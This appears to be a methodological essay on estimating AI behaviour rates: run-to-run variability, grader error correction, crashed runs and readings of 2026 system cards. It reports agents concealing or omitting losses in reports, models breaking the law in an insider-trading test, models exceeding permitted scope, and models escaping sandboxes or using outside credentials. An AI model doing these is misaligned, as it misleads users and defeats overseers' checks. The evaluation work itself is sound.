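The theory does not fully account for the judge's errors. If everyone uses the same judge, the judge becomes a fixed condition, and the formula counts its particular errors as real differences between models. A judge that mistakes vague reports for honest ones would make vague models look honest. Repeated grading would not expose this. A simulated judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), for example, gives identical scores every time until the wording of its instructions changes. So an evaluator also needs a rule for which differences can be attributed to the model.

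### Variation within a person

Psychologists have long argued about whether variation in a person's behaviour is error or part of the person's character. William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. A fairly outgoing person is talkative at some times and quiet at others, and the trait is the whole pattern.

The evidence for such variation is strong. *How Stable, Really?* summarises studies in which Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher repeatedly asked people how they had behaved in the previous half hour. Behaviour varied more within individuals than between them, but scores on ordinary trait questionnaires predicted people's average behaviour. In more recent data from *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.48 for extraversion to 0.58 for agreeableness, so 42% to 52% of the variance was within people.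 *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* makes a similar case for mental ability.

This supports the distribution view, since we wouldn't call an outgoing person's quiet hours measurement errors. However, in *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014) separate the distribution, which describes how someone acts, from the mechanisms that explain it. Two agents could both disclose their mistakes in 30% of runs for different reasons, and a developer might have to treat the two agents differently.

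Fleeson's participants moved between situations all day, so much of the variation in each person's behaviour resembles differences between scenarios. Donald Fiske and Laura Rice's 1955 work is closer to repeated runs because it includes variation in a person's response to the same stimulus in the same situation. According to the entry on cognitive variability in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they separated systematic variation, such as a regular cycle, from unsystematic variation. An evaluator can likewise separate changes in success rate that follow the server's daily traffic from differences that come from the random draw.

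Biologists face the same question with animals. *Towards powerful experimental and statistical approaches to study intraindividual variability* reports about 15 activity measurements for each of 104 male guppies. It suggests that unexplained variation within an individual may itself be a trait, whereas other researchers might look for a stimulus they had failed to control. Hermit crabs, for example, behaved less predictably when there were signs of a predator, which may make them harder to catch. It is hard to rule out an unnoticed stimulus with a fish, but an evaluator can fix an open language model's seed, tools and arithmetic and see whether any variation remains.

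### Dispositions as proportions of cases

Philosophers have a similar debate about when an object has a disposition, such as fragility. In *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the specific cases. Fragility then comes in degrees, and one odd case doesn't determine whether an object is fragile. A sturdy block of concrete might break if it landed at one exact angle, and a fragile glass might survive one lucky fall. Such cases are a problem for the simpler account, on which an object is fragile if it would break when dropped.

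This account fits the rates that evaluators report. For a language model, a specific case could include the seed, the load on the server and the reply from each tool. A greedy run is then a single case, like one fall at one angle. The account leaves open which cases to include and how much weight to give each, so evaluators still have to choose a universe of generalization.

### Where the comparison with people fails

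If an experimenter asks someone the same question twice, the person's memory of the first answer can affect the second. A model can start from exactly the same text 1,000 times, so it is much easier to measure how often a model does something in one fixed situation than how often a person does.

A model also differs from a person in having a temperature setting. An operator can change the model's whole distribution of responses with this one number, so the rate of a behaviour means little without the model's settings.

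A model can show one kind of variability without another, even if the two may go together in people. Hills and Raine (1958), in *Correlates of Intra-Individual Response Variability*, studied 43 new law students and found that variability on identical questions from one test to the next was closely related to variability on similar questions within a test. A model with greedy decoding and deterministic kernels always gives the same answer to an identical question, but can still give very different answers to similar questions.

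Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models, with the questions in 250 random orders and the temperature mostly at 0 (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026). Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. They conclude that language models, unlike people, may have no stable core of behaviour.

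The result shows that the models are sensitive to context. Each new order changed which questions and answers came earlier in the conversation, so the runs were different scenarios. A model that always gave the same answers for a given order could still produce all this variation. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the human figures came from published norms and nobody answered the questionnaire in 250 different orders.

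In the study, answers generally varied more from run to run with reasoning switched on, although several models gave a higher probability to the answer they chose. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, so both the order and the random draw varied. A likely explanation is that a model settles on an answer while it reasons, so that answer has a high probability by the time the model writes it, but the reasoning in another run may lead to a different answer. The probability of the final token can therefore be a poor guide to how often the model gives that answer when run from the start of the scenario.

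### Two questions for each source

In most cases, a difference counts as the model's behaviour if it affects the outcome through the model's own choices and would also occur in the conditions where the estimate should apply. The second requirement comes from generalizability theory. The first is needed because, with a fixed grader, the second alone could count differences caused by the grader as the model's behaviour.

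A difference passes through the model's choices if the outcome changed because the model wrote or did something different. "The model" includes its decoder and the stated sampling settings, since the weights alone do not determine which token is produced.

| Source | Through the model's choices? | Would it occur in use? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | Yes, if the settings match | Part of the disposition |
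| Numerical nondeterminism | Yes, at near-ties | Yes, if the servers work the same way | Part of the behaviour of the model as served; an error if the estimate should hold on other servers |
| Differing tool replies | Yes, if the model reacts to them | Depends on how often each reply occurs in use | The reaction belongs to the model, and the frequency of each reply to the environment |
| Crashes | No, unless the model's actions caused them | Sometimes | Usually an error in the disposition, but part of the system's failure rate if users would see them |
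| Grader noise | No | No, unless the product contains the grader | Measurement error |

The conclusion about rounding differs from the distribution view, in which rounding is always an error. Unlike the system view, the conclusion about crashes excludes machine failures from the model's behaviour, even when users would suffer from them. An evaluator can still report the system's failure rate separately.

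Noise from the grader counts only when the grader is part of the product. Some products, for example, use a second model to check an agent's messages and block bad ones. Users will notice if that checker is inconsistent, so its noise belongs in the estimate for the product, though it isn't evidence of the agent's own disposition.

Whether a crash counts as the model's behaviour depends on its cause. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the screens and menus of cars. Its developers ran it five times on each of six scenarios, and each run ended in "OK", "BUG" or an error. The paper attributes most of the variation to runs that stopped with an error before they reached a verdict, and reports that completed runs of a scenario never contradicted each other. The totals suggest an exception. Of the 30 runs, 25 matched their scenario's most common result. Three scenarios gave the same result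 five times and two gave it four times, which accounts for 23 of the 25. The sixth scenario therefore had only two matching runs out of five, so it must have produced all three results, including both "OK" and "BUG".

Some of *ARIA*'s errors occurred because a run exceeded its step limit. If the agent wandered through the menus until it ran out of steps, its choices led to the failure. The same is true of an agent that installs so many packages that its container runs out of memory. Whether such failures belong in the estimate depends on whether the real product has the same limits. A network fault that would have stopped any agent is different, because the model did not cause it.

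### A near-tie that the server decides

Joshi and colleagues imagine a model continuing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". It gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%, and a small change in rounding reverses their order. Suppose the product runs at temperature 0 and rounding puts "butter" ahead whenever the server is busy, which is 90% of the time. Users will then see "butter" in 90% of answers.

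The fact that other users' requests decided this result may not be enough to rule it out as the model's choice. The seed for random sampling also comes from outside the network, and few people would exclude sampling for that reason. The two cases differ in what determines the frequencies. With sampling at *T* = 1, the model's probabilities produce a nearly even split, whereas at *T* = 0 the server's traffic produces the 90%.

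The 90% is therefore a correct rate for this product on this server, but it could fall to 20% on a quieter one. On other servers, the model would still give the two words almost equal probabilities. An evaluator who wants the product's rate should test under realistic traffic and, as Kadadekar advises, on the exact serving setup, because a test on an idle server at night would produce no "butter".

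### A test at the wrong temperature

If a tester uses *T* = 0 and the product runs at *T* = 1, the model can make different choices from run to run in the product, and the test misses those differences. The test result is correct only for a setting the product doesn't use. The error can be large. In the insider trading scenario, the Qwen and DeepSeek models broke the law about ten times as often at *T* = 0.7 as at *T* = 0.

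The tester has to repeat the test at the product's temperature, or report the result as a rate for *T* = 0 only. If customers can choose the temperature, no single temperature is correct. For example, suppose an agent never misbehaves at *T* = 0 but misbehaves in 27% of runs at *T* = 1. If 60% of its use is at *T* = 1 and the rest at *T* = 0, its overall rate is 16%. That rate depends on the customers' choices as well as on the agent, so the two separate rates are more useful to anyone whose use is split differently.

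The same problem affects comparisons between models. In the confidence study, DeepSeek ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the others used greedy decoding, so a difference in how consistently they answered could come from the settings.

### A tool failure that the model handles badly

Suppose the agent in the shop scenario counts the live orders before it writes its report. When the count comes back, it conceals the loss in 5% of those runs. When the query times out, it assumes all is well and leaves out the loss in 80% of those runs. The environment causes the time-out, but the agent's decision to report success without having checked counts as the model's behaviour.

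If the test database times out in 30% of runs, the observed rate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%.

If the real database times out in only 2% of runs, the rate in use is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 80% = 6.5%.

The evaluator should measure how the agent reacts to each reply, including a time-out, and weight that reaction by how often the reply occurs in use. Discarding the runs with a time-out would hide a serious weakness, while keeping them all would make it look far more common than it is.

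Injecting faults deliberately is a good way to measure how a model reacts to them. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate with injected faults by its rate without them, and most of their models did nearly as well with faults as without. They chose the 20% fault rate themselves, so the success rate with faults does not estimate how the agents would do in ordinary use. A success rate may also miss failures like the one in the shop scenario, where the agent finishes the clean-up but misleads the user about it.

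### A model that changes without notice

Suppose an agent conceals its mistake in 10% of 500 runs. The company then replaces the model without changing its name, and the agent conceals its mistake in 50% of the next 500. The answer to both questions is yes, because the difference passes through the models' choices and real users would meet it too. But the pooled rate of 30% is not the rate of either version.

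The two questions are framed for one model, but a silent update means there are two to describe. Joshi and colleagues class both silent updates and rounding as system-level nondeterminism. However, the same frequencies come back as server traffic rises and falls, while the old frequencies usually do not return after an update. An evaluator who knows when the change happened should report two dispositions, each with its dates.

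The pooled figure could still describe what customers experienced over the whole period, if they used the service equally before and after the change. It would be a bad forecast, because the next customer will use only the new version. If the evaluator suspects a change but can't tell when it happened, the result describes the named service between two dates, not any particular model.

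## How do these decisions change the estimate and its error bar?

Suppose an evaluator runs the shop scenario 100 times to measure how often the agent's report leaves out the lost orders. The test machine kills ten of the runs before the agent writes a report. A language-model grader labels 18 of the 90 reports as omissions. The observed rate is 18/90 = 0.20, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/90) = 0.042. This estimate treats every label as correct and ignores the ten missing reports.

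### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose people have checked the grader against their own labels. It catches 90% of true omissions (its *sensitivity*, *Se*) and clears 95% of honest reports (its *specificity*, *Sp*). If the true rate of omissions is θ, the share of reports that the grader labels as omissions is

*p* = θ · *Se* + (1 − θ)(1 − *Sp*).

The first term covers the omissions that the grader catches, and the second covers the honest reports that it wrongly flags. Solving for θ gives

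θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.176.

About 16 of the 90 reports are omissions. The grader catches 14 of those and wrongly flags four of the 74 honest reports, so it flags 18 in total.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that the raw rate is too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. For the grader in this example, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of one third.

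The correction also widens the error bar, because dividing by 0.85 magnifies the sampling error: 0.042/0.85 = 0.050. The 90% and 95% are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues add that uncertainty to the variance:

Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of graded runs. To check the grader, people labelled *m*₀ honest reports and *m*₁ omissions.

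| Reports used to check the grader | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (error rates known exactly) | 0.050 |
| 100 honest reports and 100 omissions | 0.054 |
| 20 honest reports and 20 omissions | 0.070 |

Most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most reports are honest and even a small false-alarm rate among them produces many false omissions. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labelling work, and following it here would mean labelling nearly three honest reports per omission.

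With only 90 reports, though, people could read them all. If they made no mistakes, the standard error would be 0.040, lower than any in the table. The correction is more useful when an evaluator can produce far more runs than people can read. For example, 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.038, and adding an almost unlimited number of graded runs would reduce it to about 0.028.

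That gain requires an accurate grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### When the correction fails

The formula gives a negative rate if the grader flags fewer reports than its false alarms alone should produce. With three flags in 90 reports, for example, the corrected rate would be −0.02. A negative rate can occur by chance when the behaviour is rare, or because the estimated specificity is wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one data set was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

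*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redraws the grader's error rates at random 10,000 times so that its intervals reflect the uncertainty about the grader. It also sets negative estimates to zero, but a corrected rate of zero does not show that the behaviour never occurs. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of conversations with an agent that handles transactions. The judge had flagged none in that batch, so no formula could recover the defects from its results.

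The correction can also make a comparison less accurate if the grader is better at judging one model than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points lower, and the 95% interval for the difference was entirely below zero.

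The size of the error depends on the formula's denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, because dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. In the shop example it is 0.85, but for Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

The same problem can arise between scenarios. A grader that clears 95% of honest reports on average might wrongly flag half of them in one scenario, so the evaluator should check the grader on reports from the shop scenario.

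Another method, PPI++, starts from the rate in the human-labelled transcripts and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the grader's rate on all transcripts and its rate on the labelled ones. Fiedler cites simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) in which PPI++ was more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula. With separate human labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in the biology test, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap.

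Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of this method is biased if the behaviour is more common in the labelled transcripts than in the rest. Rogan and Gladen's formula avoids that bias as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both groups. If people label a random sample of the 90 shop reports, the labelled reports will represent the rest, and either method is reasonable.

### Ten runs without a report

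The simplest way to treat the ten killed runs is to drop them and report 0.176. Suppose that a share *r* of them would have ended in an omission if the machine had kept working. The rate over all 100 runs would then be

0.9 × 0.176 + 0.1 × *r*,

which equals 0.176 only if *r* is also 0.176. A network fault that strikes at random should meet this condition, at least on average. A memory limit may not, because the agent's actions affect how much memory it uses.

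Suppose the agent checks for damage in 50 of the 100 runs by loading the whole orders table, and the machine kills ten of those 50. Two of the 40 that finish end in an omission, as do 14 of the 50 runs without a check. The omission rate among finished runs is 16/90 = 0.178. If the killed runs would have had the same 5% rate as the other runs with a check, the rate over all 100 runs would be 0.165. Dropping the killed runs would then make the agent look slightly worse, because most of them would have been honest.

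The evaluator can make this adjustment if the transcripts of the killed runs show what the agent did before the crash. The adjustment still assumes that the killed runs would have ended like the finished runs that started the same way.

Without that assumption, the evaluator can calculate the two extremes. If none of the ten unfinished runs would have ended in an omission, the rate is 0.9 × 0.176 = 0.16. If all ten would have, it is 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26. The grader correction comes first because it applies only to the 90 reports that the grader read. With sampling error included, a 95% interval that allows for both extremes runs from about 0.07 to 0.35, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 for the 90 finished runs alone. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

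More runs would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the extremes. If the machine killed 100 of 1,000 runs, that gap would still be 10 percentage points.

Replacing each killed run with a new one doesn't help either. The evaluator would have 100 finished runs, but they would over-represent the kinds of run that finish, just as the 90 do. It is better to repeat the killed runs with the same seeds and more memory, or to resume them from a saved state. Both methods recover the missing reports only if the evaluator controls the seeds, the arithmetic and the tools. Even an approximate repeat, though, gives some evidence about *r*.

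### When the agent caused the crash

A crash has to stay in the estimate if the agent's choices caused it and the real product has the same limits. Suppose all ten runs crashed because the agent loaded the whole orders table and ran out of memory, and the shop's system would have stopped it too. The ten runs then have a known result, which is that the user receives no report.

Whether that counts as a 1 depends on the *target quantity*, the exact rate the evaluator wants to estimate. The estimate is 16% if the target is how often the agent writes a report that leaves out the loss, and 26% if it is how often the user never hears about the loss. These are the same figures as the two extremes above, but each now estimates a different target quantity. The 17.6% from finished runs applies only to cases where the agent manages to write a report.

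If the shop's system has more memory than the test machine, the evaluator should repeat the test with the shop's memory limit. The crashes under the lower limit show how the agent uses memory, but not what it would have told this user.

### More runs or more gradings?

Regrading saved transcripts reduces grader noise, while new runs reduce every random part of the error. In the earlier regrading example, the variance was 0.167 between transcripts and 0.060 from the grader. With *n* runs and *k* gradings of each transcript, the standard error is

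√(0.167/*n* + 0.060/(*nk*)).

| Runs | Gradings per run | Total gradings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.106 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.048 |

Even unlimited regrading of 20 transcripts would leave a standard error of 0.091. If runs cost little, the evaluator should therefore grade each transcript once and spend the rest of the budget on more runs.

Long agent runs can cost far more than a grading. If a run costs *C* and a grading costs *c*, the best number of gradings per run is about

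√((0.060/0.167) × (*C*/*c*)).

With runs at $10 and gradings at $0.10, this gives six gradings per run. A budget of $200 would pay for 19 runs graded once, with a standard error of 0.109, or the same 19 runs graded five times, with a standard error of 0.097. Grading each run a second time is worth the money if a run costs more than about 5.5 times as much as a grading. If the grader's error rates are poorly known, the money may be better spent on human labels.

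When the goal is to estimate an average over many possible scenarios, running many scenarios once each gives the smallest standard error for a fixed total number of runs, because repeating a scenario does not average out the differences between scenarios. In a simulation with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found that when each question was asked three times, the two-thirds of runs that were repeats added almost no precision. But a single run per scenario cannot show how often the behaviour occurs in any one of them.

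Repeated grading also did little to reduce the standard error in Messing's safety experiment. Compared with one judge and one set of instructions, three judges with three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only 3% more, at 120 times the cost. This result applies only to repeated grading, so it does not mean that running the model repeatedly is a waste.

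An evaluator who doesn't know the variances can estimate them from a pilot. Messing suggests at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats. A pilot of that size takes about 180 calls, costs less than a dollar and is enough to identify the largest source of variance.

### What to report

The result for the shop scenario means little without the choices behind it. A full report could contain the following, with invented details where the example has left them open:

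| Item | Entry for the shop scenario |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of runs in which the agent's report would leave out the loss if the test machine never failed |
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature 1, no top-p limit |
| Serving setup | The company's public service, standard kernels, no control over batches |
| Test environment | Memory and time limits, versions of the tools |
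| Dates | Ten runs on each of ten days, with the dates |
| Runs and gradings | 100 runs started, 90 finished, each graded once |
| Failed runs | Ten killed by the test machine and left out; the rate would be 0.16 or 0.26 at the extremes |
| Grader | Name and version; sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, from 100 omissions and 100 honest reports |
| Result | Raw rate 0.20; corrected rate 0.18, standard error 0.054 |

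Anthropic recommends running public coding tests at several times and on several days to average out changes in the service. If the results differ between days by more than chance would explain, the standard error also has to include that variation.

Fiedler also recommends stating which kinds of randomness a report's intervals cover. The 0.054 above covers the randomness from sampling runs and from checking the grader. It doesn't cover the choice of grader or the possibility that the remaining runs don't represent the ten missing ones. Leaving out a source of variation can make an interval much too narrow. In Messing's safety data, 95% intervals that ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions contained the target value only 80% of the time.

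### System cards in 2026

AI companies describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Unless the card says otherwise, its results come from the final version of the model, and each section names the configuration tested. For a test of how often the model reasons about being graded, the card names Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, describes its instructions, and gives 95% confidence intervals for a comparison with Claude Opus 5.

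Other figures in the card are harder to use. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment "in one of thousands of trials". The rate would be 0.05% if there were 2,000 trials and about 0.01% if there were 9,000.

The card also reports that an automated monitor found the model working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. When the rate is this low, even rare errors by the monitor can greatly distort the estimate. A monitor with a specificity of 99.9% would flag 0.1% of harmless completions, more than ten times the reported rate, so people have to check what it flags. If the monitor catches only half of the real cases, the true rate is twice the confirmed rate.

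Anthropic had a draft of the card's alignment section reviewed by an older model, Claude Mythos 5, which pointed out that the draft left out one borderline result. Anthropic explained that the result was within noise. That is a weak reason to leave it out, because a small increase can be within noise in each of several system cards and still be clear when someone combines them. Combining them is possible only if every card reports the figure and its error bar.

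In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The sentence with these figures does not give the number of runs. At 95% confidence, zero cases in 20 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. Even 20 runs of each model would be enough to show an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would leave the size of the remaining risk unclear.

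OpenAI was more careful in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing it, OpenAI clarified that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The card records this change in a dated log, so readers can see which version of a claim they are citing.

Even with many scenarios, some differences may not be meaningful. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

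If each model ran each scenario once and the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be about 0.6 points, three times the gap. The gap amounts to about four scenarios. Even if the models differed only in those four, all four differences would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The 2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 is about three standard errors.

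The definition of the target quantity should also include the rule that turns a score into a 0 or 1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. A judge scored from 1 to 10 whether the model's internal activity showed that it treated the situation as a test. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5 scored 6 or more.

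A score of 6 means the suspicion affected a concrete choice, so the 43% leaves out transcripts in which the model suspected a test but the suspicion didn't affect such a choice. cheema argues that the card's wording leaves this unclear. The full distribution of scores would show how many transcripts fall just below the cut-off, and so how much a slightly more lenient judge would raise the 43%.

Outside evaluators may also test a different version from the one people use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the evaluator METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the released one. A rate measured on the early version would need a separate entry with its own name and dates.
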